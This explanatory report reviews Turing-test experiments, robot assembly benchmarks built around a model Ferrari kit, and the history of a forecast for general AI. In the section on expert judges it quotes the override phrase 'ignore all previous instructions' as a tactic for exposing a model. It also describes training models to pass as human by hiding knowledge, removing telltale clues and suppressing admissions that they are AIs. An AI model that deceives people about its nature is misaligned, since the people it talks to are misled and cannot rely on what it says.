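The longest recent games took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do badly in these games, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They published this prediction in advance. But in 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times.

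Each participant judged one game while answering another judge's questions, so the hour allowed less questioning than its length suggests. Judges asked only about five questions each, so they learned less than Jones and Bergen's judges could in fifteen minutes. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer so that it could match it, which removed a possible clue.

With so few games, a result near 50% is also weak evidence that the judges could not tell the difference. Without the undecided games, the data are consistent with a true success rate from about 35% to 67%.

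Knowing the person the machine imitates may help a judge. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of that researcher's private messages. Friends and colleagues then chatted for up to ten minutes with the system and the real person. They chose the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, which is not clearly better than chance. The rules limited the conversation to a set topic, such as how to save a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and banned questions about shared memories that would have given the answer away.

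| Experiment | AI system | Length of a game | Games | Judge chose the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, short games | GPT-4.5 with persona | up to 5 minutes | 254 | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen, long games | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 150 | 41% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | no limit; mean 14 minutes | 37 | 97% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | 30 to 100 minutes | 36 | 47% |
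| Wellyanto and colleagues | imitation of one researcher | up to 10 minutes | 20 | 65% |

All of these experiments used only text, and none recruited AI experts as judges.

### Voice and pictures

Machines have had more trouble passing as human in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of spoken conversation, judges classified 73% of all dialogues correctly and 84% of those between a person and a machine. In Jones and Bergen's text games, judges often did worse than chance against the best models.

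However, the test in the general AI question is easier than live speech. Participants exchange audio files, so the machine could take half a minute to produce a convincing recording. It would not have to interrupt, hesitate or laugh at the right moment, but it would still have to understand what the judge sent, including background noises and tone of voice.

Experiments with images mostly test separate tasks instead of long conversations. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 small tests with 1,916 human judges. The tasks included writing captions, naming the colours in a picture and predicting where a person would look. As their title indicates, machines are getting closer to people at these tasks, but a judge who sees one caption has far less evidence than one who can ask about the photograph for ten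 minutes.

### What expert judges could exploit

Ordinary judges tend to ask unhelpful questions. In 61% of Jones and Bergen's short games, the judge made small talk about topics such as jobs and daily activities. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, probably because models are trained on a great deal of text about falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Judges did best with two tactics that few of them tried. They typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or used a "jailbreak", an instruction meant to make a model drop its role (for example, to ignore all previous instructions).

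The Finnish judges had a similar problem. Half of them began by looking at language style, which was the least accurate approach. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human 23 times and were right only twice. Questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models worked better, although this result was not quite statistically significant.

A good expert would know all this before the test began. But experience with AI is not enough, since Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between judges' accuracy and how much they said they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. Barnett's later rules call more specifically for an understanding of how current systems fail.

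The conversations do contain clues that ordinary judges miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tests how well language models can judge. The researchers gave each model pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games and asked which one was the conversation between two humans. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78% of the time. The original judges were right in 53% of the five-minute games, counting all the machines together. The comparison is rough, because the model could read the finished transcripts without time pressure and did not have to hold a conversation. Still, a few minutes of chat held enough evidence to identify the human much more often than the judges did. A developer could use such a detector in training to teach a machine to remove the clues.

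Showing too much knowledge is another sign that a participant is a machine. Some of the most accurate judgements in Jones and Bergen's games came from judges who picked the participant who didn't know something as the human. An expert could ask about medieval tax law, the chemistry of glazes and the rules of kabaddi, and become suspicious of anyone who knew all three. To pass, the machine has to hide any knowledge that the person it claims to be wouldn't have. It must also keep its invented life story consistent for two hours, which may be easier than it sounds because a two-hour chat is short compared with the texts that current models can take in at once.

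Trick questions used to be a reliable way to catch a language model. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, was designed for people to do better than machines. Nine people averaged 83.7%. The site's operators once wrote that these people outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable with 81.9%, but have since crossed that sentence out.

Models still make more errors with pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. The team at Google started from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, which is roughly how an expert judge would prepare for a Turing test.

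The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four similar versions, and when the researchers required a model to answer all four correctly over repeated tries, the average fell to 85.8%. The best model reached 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

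These error rates matter more in a long test than in a short one. At the pace of Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, each two-hour conversation would contain about 176 messages, roughly half of them from the judge. If the judge asks 40 questions like these and the machine has a 97% chance of answering each one correctly, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.97^40, or about 70%. In a five-minute test, with time for perhaps two such questions, the chance is about 6%.

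People make careless errors too, so a mistake does not prove that the participant is a machine. A confederate who got one question in a hundred wrong would have a 33% chance of making at least one mistake in 40 questions. The judge would learn more by asking for the same kind of count in four similar pictures. An attentive person who understands the task will usually get all four right, while a model may get three right and then miss an obvious mug in the fourth. This seems one of the more likely ways for an informed judge to catch current systems in a two-hour test, if that is possible.

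### Refusals and other habits of commercial models

One objection to taking the short tests seriously is that a judge can easily expose a commercial model by asking for something it is trained to refuse, such as an obscene joke or an insult, which the model will politely decline to provide. Some models also say they are AIs when asked. To choose a model, Temtsin and colleagues gave candidates prompts for playing the game, asked them whether they were bots, and rejected any that still said yes.

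These habits reflect how companies want their products to behave, and a developer could build a system for the test without them. A prompt alone can remove some of them, and Jones and Bergen point out that developers could fine-tune a model to behave the same way without a prompt. The weights of LLaMa are public, so outsiders can do this without Meta's help. A machine can also refuse some requests, as long as it declines as a person would, since many people would decline to write an obscene joke for a stranger.

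Because the models need a special prompt, the people who write it may deserve some of the credit. Bergen commented in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how. The Finnish experiment weakens that argument, because Segersven and Henttonen described the test to the model and asked it to write the prompt itself. It proposed the persona of a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who wrote short, slightly inconsistent messages and sometimes forgot details. The researchers added only an instruction about answer length.

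The requirement of a single unified system limits special preparation. A developer who changes only the prompt between tasks is clearly using the same system. But if the developer trains one copy of a model to chat like a student and uses another copy for the exam, critics could say these are two systems. The developer could avoid the dispute by training a single model to play a forgetful 19-year-old when it has to pass as human and to answer the virology questions when it takes an exam.

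## Robot demonstrations and the model car

Current AI is probably furthest from meeting the model car requirement. By late November 2026, AI systems had made robots sort metal brackets on car production lines, tie a knot in a rope and fit a part onto a simulated cart. There is no sign that an AI system had built the Ferrari, or a comparable kit, from its instructions. However, the best systems improved very quickly that autumn, and the wording of the requirement lets developers make the task easier in several ways.

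### The kit

The kit reproduces the car that Gilles Villeneuve drove in the 1979 Formula One season. *Ferrari 312 T4 F1 1979*, an entry in the Scalemates database of scale models, gives 2014 as the release year and lists De Agostini, Centauria and Agora Models as brands that have sold the kit. The kit began as a partwork, a product that customers receive in instalments, each with a few parts and a few pages of instructions.

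The kit has about 450 parts, according to Agora Models' *1979 Ferrari 312 T4*. The finished car is 55 cm long and weighs 2.65 kg. Its body and chassis are die-cast metal, the details are plastic, and the suspension works. The parts come painted, so the builder mainly joins them with screws, glue or magnets, or by pressing them together.

The instructions are numbered photographs with a sentence or two beside each. Centauria's *Build the Ferrari* (2014), the guide to the first pack, covers the front spoiler, a wheel, the driver's seat and part of the suspension in 60 steps. Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 02* has 52 steps, and its *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 12*, the last guide in the series, has 68. These three guides cover 25 of the 112 stages in 180 steps, so the whole car probably takes about 800. The steps vary in size. One is just a photograph of the spoiler with its bracket in place, while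 in another the builder connects all the leads between the distributor and the spark plugs.

An official building time is hard to find, but the number of steps gives a rough estimate. If a careful beginner averages three to five minutes per step, 800 steps take 40 to 67 hours. The decals (thin printed transfers) on the spoiler add several hours of drying time.

### What the robot would have to do

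Reading the guide is probably one of the easier parts of the job for a current AI model, but many sentences only make sense with the photograph beside them, where yellow circles and arrows mark pins, notches and screw holes. The guides also contain inconsistencies. The second pack has a table of 16 screw types, lettered A to P, which the text describes as complete, yet the last pack includes types R, S and T. Stage 109 is titled "Magnetic hubcaps set", but its steps describe fitting the rear wing, and the hubcaps go on in stage 111.

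The robot must also tell similar parts apart. J and N screws have the same diameter, length, head shape and colour. Only their threads differ, because J cuts its own groove in plastic while N fits a ready-made thread in metal. Each side of the engine has six intake trumpets, small tubes numbered 1 to 6 in order of increasing height. The numbers are on the packaging, so a robot that emptied the packet onto the table would have to sort the trumpets by height.

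Many parts are too small to handle comfortably with fingers. The shortest screws are 3 mm long, and the builder uses tweezers to place the fuel injectors. The fire extinguisher's pressure gauge in Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 04* has a separate base, dial and glass.

Aligning the parts is easier than their size suggests, because many have notches or off-centre pins that allow only one orientation. Judging how much force to use is harder. The builder has to press firmly to join the crankcase to the top of the engine. If a trumpet resists, however, the builder should widen the hole slightly with a file instead of forcing it, and must avoid touching the trumpet's delicate mesh. The builder also has to tighten the front wheel's screw fully and then loosen it half a turn so that the wheel can rotate.

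Builders also run into problems that the guide doesn't mention. In *Deaugostini ( Centauria ) Ferrari 312T4*, a discussion on a forum for Ferrari enthusiasts, spirot (2021) described the tyres as very hard. The suspension screws, spirot wrote, needed a lot of force and some heat, and still had some play afterwards. A robot that repeated a fixed sequence of movements would probably get stuck on such parts.

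Flexible parts are difficult because they change shape as the robot moves them. To apply a decal, the builder soaks it in warm water for about 30 seconds, slides it off its backing sheet with tweezers and adjusts it with a cotton bud while still wet. The engine has twelve spark plug leads in two lengths. Each must run from the distributor, in front of the trumpets and under a flange, to its own pin on the engine. Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 03* includes a similar step for fuel lines.

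Most stages end with a photograph of the result, which the builder can use to look for mistakes, though not every visible problem is one. The front brake disc is loose when the builder first fits it, because the parts that will hold it arrive in a later stage. The stage where the builder fits the disc also comes with four type C screws and uses only three, so a leftover screw doesn't necessarily mean that the builder has missed a step.

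The robot must also keep track of its work for days. The tail light's body and glass arrive in stage 106, the builder joins them in stage 107, and the light goes onto the car in stage 112. Some stages undo earlier ones. To replace the rear suspension support, the builder takes off the wing, several screws and the shock absorbers, and must later put the screws and shock absorbers back in the right places. A system that can keep written notes should be able to manage this, since it mostly needs a list of completed steps and loose parts.

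### How small errors add up

Even a low error rate produces mistakes over hundreds of steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. With 99.9% success per step, a robot has a 61% chance of completing 500 steps without an error. With 99% success, the chance is 0.7%. For 800 steps, the chances fall to 45% and 0.03%.

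This calculation is too pessimistic for a robot that can correct its mistakes, as human builders do. Suppose a robot makes an error in a share e of its steps and then notices and repairs a share r of those errors. The chance that it finishes without an uncorrected error is

(1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

| Success per step | Share of errors repaired | No uncorrected error in 500 steps | No uncorrected error in 800 steps |
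|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | none | 61% | 45% |
| 99% | none | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 45% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 92% |
| 96% | 90% | 13% | 4% |
| 96% | 99% | 82% | 73% |

A robot that fails at 4% of steps but repairs 99% of its failures is therefore more likely to finish correctly than one that fails at 0.1% of steps and never detects its failures.

A robot can often recover from a failed step by trying again. If it succeeds in 90% of its attempts, the chance that it fails three times in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so allowing three attempts raises its success rate on that step to 99.9%. A robot that succeeds 75% of the time needs five attempts to reach the same rate, and one that succeeds 52% of the time needs ten. Retrying works only if the robot can tell that it has failed and the failed attempt does no damage.

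Some errors, such as putting glue on the wrong surface, tearing a decal or stripping a screw thread, can permanently ruin a part. If a robot makes an error in 1% of its steps, and 5% of those errors are beyond repair, it has a 78% chance of completing 500 steps without permanent damage, however carefully it checks its work. The requirement does not rule out spare parts, which would improve its chances.

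Checking can also cause trouble. Suppose a robot wrongly suspects a fault in 1% of the steps it has done correctly. Over 800 steps, it would take something apart unnecessarily about eight times, and each time it could lose a screw or bend a part. Missing a real fault until later is also a problem, because a badly seated injector is easy to fix at once but much harder to reach after the flange, the trumpets and the crankcase are in place.

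The formula also treats all steps as equally hard and independent, which they are not. A robot could succeed at 99% of the steps and still fail at decals every time, in which case more attempts would not help. The robot's weakest ability therefore matters more than its average success rate. However, the system only has to assemble the car "satisfactorily", so a slightly crooked decal would probably be acceptable.

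### Robots that assemble and sort

Robots have assembled products in factories for decades, but engineers have usually programmed them for one product. In 2018, researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore used two industrial arms to build the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes. The researchers worked out and programmed the order of the steps themselves, so the robots did not have to understand a manual. More recently, other researchers have used AI models to turn the pictures in furniture manuals into assembly plans, with separate programs to locate the parts and move the robot. This is closer to what the general AI question requires, although a chair has far fewer parts than the model Ferrari.

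The US standards agency NIST has designed task boards for comparing how well robots assemble things. The boards have pegs, gears, screws, electrical connectors, belts and cables to fit. A good result on them would show that a robot can do many of the kit's mechanical operations one at a time. It would be little evidence that the robot can apply decals or glue, or do hundreds of operations in the right order.

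The newer approach is to train one model for many tasks. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and produces the robot's movements. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a model that Parada (2026) described in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable of this type.

Google DeepMind and its partners tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line needed. It worked autonomously and succeeded 96% of the time, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The test was a proof of concept, and Google did not disclose the number or length of the trials or the robot's speed.

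The developers had prepared the system for this job. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, saw the system improve markedly after a few weeks of extra training and perform only slightly worse on the real production line. That is a good sign for the model car, because a laboratory could also train its robot for a few weeks on similar kits.

Sorting brackets is like finding the right part for the next step in assembling the Ferrari. But the robot did not have to fasten the brackets to anything, and a bracket is easier to hold than a 3 mm screw. A robot that failed at 4% of the Ferrari's assembly steps would make about 32 errors in 800 steps, so it would depend heavily on being able to fix them.

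Google also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports success rates of 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. An earlier model succeeded at the mug task 29% of the time and never at the other two.

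Robot hands are improving too. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in July that the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, could tie knots and seal a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand, and pack objects tightly with a pair of two-fingered grippers. The company was still working toward human-level precision and speed. Most steps in assembling the model Ferrari are fiddly, and The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes the robots as slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks.

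### Language models in control of robots

General-purpose language models can now control robots without special training in robotics. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models controlled the robot through the same kind of software they use for programming. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

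OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, fully succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor was the closest of the ten tasks to a step in the Ferrari kit, and GPT-6.2 Astra seated the part fully in all ten attempts. But ten attempts are too few to establish a success rate of 99% or more, since a robot with a true rate of 90% would succeed ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

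The same models did very badly at other tasks. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, they got only five dishes into the rack in total, and no model ended with any laundry in the washing machine. The kit's decals and leads are flexible, like laundry, so the laundry result suggests that robots would struggle with those steps too. The evidence is indirect, because a towel is much larger than a spark plug lead and the test was run in a simulation.

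Tests on physical robots give a better picture of how well models handle flexible objects. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes one such test. The robotics company XDOF gave language models control of two-armed robots for 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of its attempts, or about 198 out of 480. Two months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in 19.6%.

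GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had previously done in this test. Other models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 earlier attempts. XDOF expects models to reach the top of its scale soon. Even so, a system that fails in more than half of its attempts at short tasks is far from being able to build a model car with 450 parts, unless it can keep trying without breaking anything.

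*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared ways of controlling a real two-armed robot, using fixed experimental set-ups at the data company Toloka. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the movements itself from what it saw, it picked the right object in 90% of attempts at the harder of two tests, while conventional robot software did so in 30%. When the model could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at the easier test. This suggests that developers should not limit the model to ready-made movements.

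Each attempt cost about $5. If every step of the Ferrari cost as much, 800 steps would cost about $4,000, a trivial sum for a large laboratory. The model's slowness was a bigger problem, and Toropov had to adjust the set-up to allow for its delays. Delays matter less in building a model car than in catching a ball, because the car does not move while the robot waits for the model, but the robot must still act before glue and wet decals dry.

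The speed of recent progress is the best reason to expect more. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines the results of many benchmarks into an index of a system's odds of beating an older robot model. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best system made no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but its odds on those tasks rose 21-fold in the following three months. Its success rate did not necessarily rise by as much.

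On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the same three months. Language models took the top two places in the index, ahead of every model designed for robots. If the pace continued, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark for real robots within a year. Three months is a short basis for a one-year projection, and most tasks on real robots were still unsolved.

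### What the wording allows

Barnett's requirement allows "the equivalent of" the Ferrari kit, which is useful because Agora Models offered the kit as a limited edition of 60 numbered sets, and it may become hard to buy. Another 1:8 metal car with hundreds of small parts, screws and wiring would clearly be equivalent, unlike a toy car with 20 parts that snap together.

It is harder to judge whether a large Lego model would count. Lego has sold a 1:8 Ferrari with 3,778 pieces, more than eight times as many as the 312 T4 kit. But Lego pieces fit together in standard ways without glue or screws, and a robot can pull them apart after a mistake. The model would test a robot's ability to follow long instructions at least as well as the metal kit, but it would require less dexterity. Metaculus could accept it as "sufficiently similar", although the words "general robotic capabilities" are a reason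 to insist on a wider range of skills.

The instructions don't make it entirely clear when the car is finished. The model has a standard rear wing by the start of the last pack. In the final ten stages, the builder replaces it with the larger wing used at Monaco and Long Beach, changes the rear tyres and makes two stands for displaying the bodywork. A robot that stopped before those stages would still have built a complete Ferrari, so a missing display stand would be a poor reason to reject its car.

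The phrase "appropriate actuators" allows the robot almost any body, so it doesn't have to look like a person or have five fingers. It could have four arms, a built-in screwdriver, suction cups for the decals and a clamp to hold the chassis. People also use tools to build the kit, so built-in tools would not give the robot an unfair advantage.

A purpose-built robot cell, an enclosed workstation with arms and equipment for one job, could therefore qualify if an AI system, rather than the engineers, works out how to do the job. Suppose engineers put every part in a numbered tray, make a holder for each sub-assembly and program the arms to move between fixed positions. The cell might build the model Ferrari perfectly, but the engineers would have done the reading and planning, and the robot would not have worked from human-readable instructions. If an AI system instead read the guide, identified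 the parts and decided how to use the same arms and clamps, the cell would only carry out the system's decisions.

Many designs would fall between these two. Developers might, for example, sort the parts beforehand or convert the photographs into a list of commands. Testers could settle such cases by giving the robot the guide to another kit, or by changing a few steps in the Ferrari's guide and seeing whether the robot followed the new version. The rules do not require this check, but a committee could reasonably ask for it before accepting that the robot had general capabilities.

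The rules don't forbid training on the Ferrari either. A laboratory could buy dozens of kits, have people assemble them using remote-controlled robots, and train a model on the recordings. The final demonstration would still be autonomous, but the system might have learned this car so well that it hardly needed the guide. Training on the published exam questions raises the same problem, but memorization is easier to detect with the car, because a robot that had only memorized the Ferrari would fail with a different kit.

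Since one demonstration is enough, a developer also doesn't need a high success rate. If a robot builds only one car in 20 correctly, a laboratory that makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success. The requirement has no time limit, so the robot could spend a month on each car. Both allowances make the requirement much easier to meet than the accumulated error rates suggest, if someone is willing to pay for the kits.

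The requirement for a single unified system favours language models over specialized robot models. On the Mercedes-Benz lines, one Gemini model kept track of the work while another controlled the arms and hands, which might not count as unified. In XDOF's test, GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model, controlled the robots itself. If such a model built the Ferrari, it would be hard to argue that a separate system had done the assembly.

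## The forecast's record from 2020 to December 2026

The community median on the general AI question moved from mid-2057 in spring 2022 to April 2030 in December 2026, a shift of about 27 years. Most of that change happened in about a year. Since spring 2023, every known value has been between April 2030 and November 2033, and the reasons for movement within that range are often unclear.

| Date of forecast | Community median | Quartile range |
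|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 2055 to mid-2057 | unknown |
| August 2022 | 2040 | unknown |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | unknown |
| 2023, after GPT-4's release | October 2031 | unknown |
| May 2024 | 2032 | unknown |
| About December 2024 | 1 January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | unknown |
| 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| Probably late June 2025 | July 2033 | unknown |
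| 13 October 2025 | October 2033 | unknown |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| By 29 January 2026 | November 2033 | unknown |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | unknown |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | unknown |
| 20 March 2026 | August 2032 | unknown |
| April 2026 | June 2032 | unknown |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 |
| Between 20 June and 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
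| 6 December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | unknown |

### From 2020 to early 2022

The median when the question opened in August 2020 is uncertain. *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2026), a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the 2020 forecast for general AI as 50 years away, which would mean about 2070. That is hard to reconcile with a plot of the question's history that a LessWrong user, Gabe M, posted under Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023). Gabe M fitted a straight line to the data, in which the forecast date fell by 5.5 years per calendar year and would have matched the current date on 9 October 2025. Extending the line back to August 2020 gives a forecast of about 2054.

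Another commenter, gwern, pointed out that the data formed an inverted V, with the forecast drifting later throughout 2021 and dropping steeply in 2022 and 2023. A straight line fitted to data of that shape is too high at both ends, so the median probably started somewhat before 2054.

The 50-year figure may be a mean. 80,000 Hours calls it a median in one place and a mean in a chart caption. The question's scale ran to 2199 at the time, and a little probability on very late dates moves a mean much more than a median. If 90% of the probability centres on 2050 and 10% sits at 2199, the mean is about 2065, while the median is only slightly later than 2050.

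It is also unclear why the forecast drifted later in 2021. As gwern remembered it, that year's research mostly confirmed that larger models kept getting better, which should have moved the date earlier. A change in the question may explain the drift. The coding requirement was added after the question opened, and in 2021 it looked far out of reach. If Barnett added it that year, forecasters had good reason to choose later dates even while AI was improving.

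### The fall of 2022 and early 2023

80,000 Hours' *Do recent breakthroughs mean transformative AI is coming sooner than we thought* (August 2022) reported that the median had fallen from 2055 to 2040. It attributed the drop to three advances from the previous six months: Google's language model PaLM, which could explain jokes; OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2; and "Socratic models", which combined several models to reason about everyday situations.

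Those three systems all appeared in April 2022. But gwern read the plot as showing that the forecast turned around in December 2021, too early for any of them to be the cause. Another commenter, dsj, replied that the data were too noisy to pick out a month, and that some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later dates than some made in late 2021. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news article from 2023, gives mid-2057 as the median forecast about a year before the article. If that is right, the median date was still decades away in spring 2022, which fits a drop that began with the April announcements better than one that began in December.

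New benchmark results could also have contributed. In Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contest, progress after one year exceeded the predictions on all three AI benchmarks. The best score on a set of difficult high school mathematics problems rose from 7% to 50%, which forecasters had expected to take more than five years. Another of the benchmarks was the subject exam that the general AI question requires.

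Newcomers can explain only a small part of the fall in the median. The number of forecasters on Metaculus's easier question did grow by about a quarter in one month that spring. But 80,000 Hours also reported that a version of the forecast that gave more weight to people with accurate records fell by 11 years, so experienced forecasters changed their minds too.

Some of the movement also came from Metaculus users catching up with people who already had earlier dates in mind. The 80,000 Hours article reports an informal poll of people interested in AI safety, whose estimates had fallen by only two to five years on average because they had expected AI to arrive sooner than Metaculus users did.

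The second large drop came between late 2022 and spring 2023. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median was still 2040 on 31 October 2022. On 24 March 2023 Leong wrote that Metaculus put general AI about ten years away, and The Decoder gave the forecast as October 2031. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023.

GPT-4 is a more convincing cause than the systems of early 2022 because it was directly relevant to the requirements. It came within four points of the threshold on the subject exam and wrote much better code than its predecessors. One commenter under Leong's post wrote that most people could not tell real progress from hype until they could try the models. That would explain why the forecast moved after the public releases, even though specialists had known about similar systems for longer. None of this was evidence about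 robots, so forecasters were either assuming that robotics would follow or giving little thought to the model car requirement.

Few people foresaw how far the forecasts would move. In July 2020, Metaculus asked what date its best forecasters would give on 1 July 2022 for the first AGI. That question predates Barnett's, so it must refer to another definition of AGI. When it closed on 26 April 2022, the median answer was May 2035, with an interquartile range from May 2031 to October 2040. The correct answer was June 2030, before that range began.

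People who later extrapolated the fall were wrong in the other direction. Gabe M fitted a line only to the data from 2022 onward. The line fell by 16 forecast years per calendar year, which put AGI at Halloween 2023. As dsj warned, the choice of model can determine such a conclusion in advance. The same data could equally be read as one steep drop in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat period.

### The plateau and the low of February 2025

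After spring 2023, the median forecast date stopped getting earlier for more than a year and a half. It was October 2031 in 2023, 2032 in May 2024, and 1 January 2032 in a copy of the Metaculus page from about December 2024. Over that period, the time remaining until the median date fell from about eight and a half years to seven.

The median then fell by 21 months in about two months, to 4 April 2030 on 22 February 2025. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, attributes the excitement of that winter to OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. The heads of the leading companies encouraged the excitement. In January 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company was confident that it knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away.

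The timing fits, but a small number of people could have produced the whole drop. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones. A common rule of thumb is that a question with n forecasters needs about √n new forecasts to change the median substantially. In December 2024 the question had 1,437 forecasters, so about 38 new forecasts would have been enough. By 22 February, 62 more people had joined. If most of them came because of the news about o3, the median could have fallen by a year or two even if the earlier 1,437 had not changed their minds.

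### The retreat of 2025

By October 2025 the median had returned to 2033. Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives the most detailed explanation of why people who follow AI became less excited that year. Developers had trained the reasoning models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and many people hoped the skill would carry over to work that is harder to check. The models improved greatly at mathematics and code but did not suddenly become able to book a flight or organize an event.

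The gains also looked hard to repeat. Wiblin, relying on analyses by the philosopher Toby Ord, reported that more than two-thirds of the improvement came from giving the models more time to think. Going from no thinking time to one minute was feasible, but there were not enough chips to give every question 10 or 100 minutes. Training was also inefficient, because a model might write hundreds of pages of reasoning and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

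Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made a similar change after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered the probability of AI fully automating AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. One reason was that for AI agents to do month-long tasks reliably by 2028, the length of the tasks they could do would have had to double every 96 days, about twice as fast as the long-term trend.

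Though these are good reasons for moving a forecast later, most of them arose too late to explain this change. A side panel on an old Metaculus page shows a median of July 2033 for the general AI question. The panel probably dates from around 30 June 2025, because its median for the easier question almost matches the one from that day. If so, the general AI median had moved more than three years later in four months, before GPT-5 came out and before the gloom that Wiblin describes in the second half of the year. By January 2026, it had moved only four months further, to November 2033.

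Public excitement was rising during those four months. In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research within two years. Someone following only the news would have expected the median to move earlier.

Part of the move to a later date would have happened without any news, because each month without a qualifying system rules out some of the early dates. If the February forecast put 5% of its probability on the next four months, and those months passed without a qualifying system, the new median would be the date by which the old forecast gave 52.5%, which is the 5% plus half of the remaining 95%. That date was probably in late 2030 or early 2031, so the passage of time explains less than a year of the move.

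A change in who was forecasting is a more likely explanation for the rest. The question had 1,499 forecasters on 22 February and about 1,800 by 13 October. If the winter's newcomers had pulled the median down, another 300 people with more ordinary views could have pulled it back up. This is a guess, because the totals do not show what the newcomers predicted. The edit to the exam requirement is an unlikely cause, because dropping the minimum score for each subject made the requirement easier to meet.

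How much later the forecast moved also depends on the starting point. Wiblin measured from July 2031, the median at the start of 2025, and got about two and a half years. From the low in February, the shift was more than three and a half years. Wiblin thought the smaller figure reflected the industry's mood fairly well but was not confident in the technical explanation for it. Companies had run into diminishing returns several times before and had always found something else to scale up.

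### The return in 2026

The median began to fall again early in 2026. It was April 2033 on 26 February, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, and other pages on the wiki show September 2032 on 15 March and August 2032 on 20 March. By April it had fallen to June 2032. It was back up to February 2033 on 20 June, according to Metaculus, but fell to April 2030 by December.

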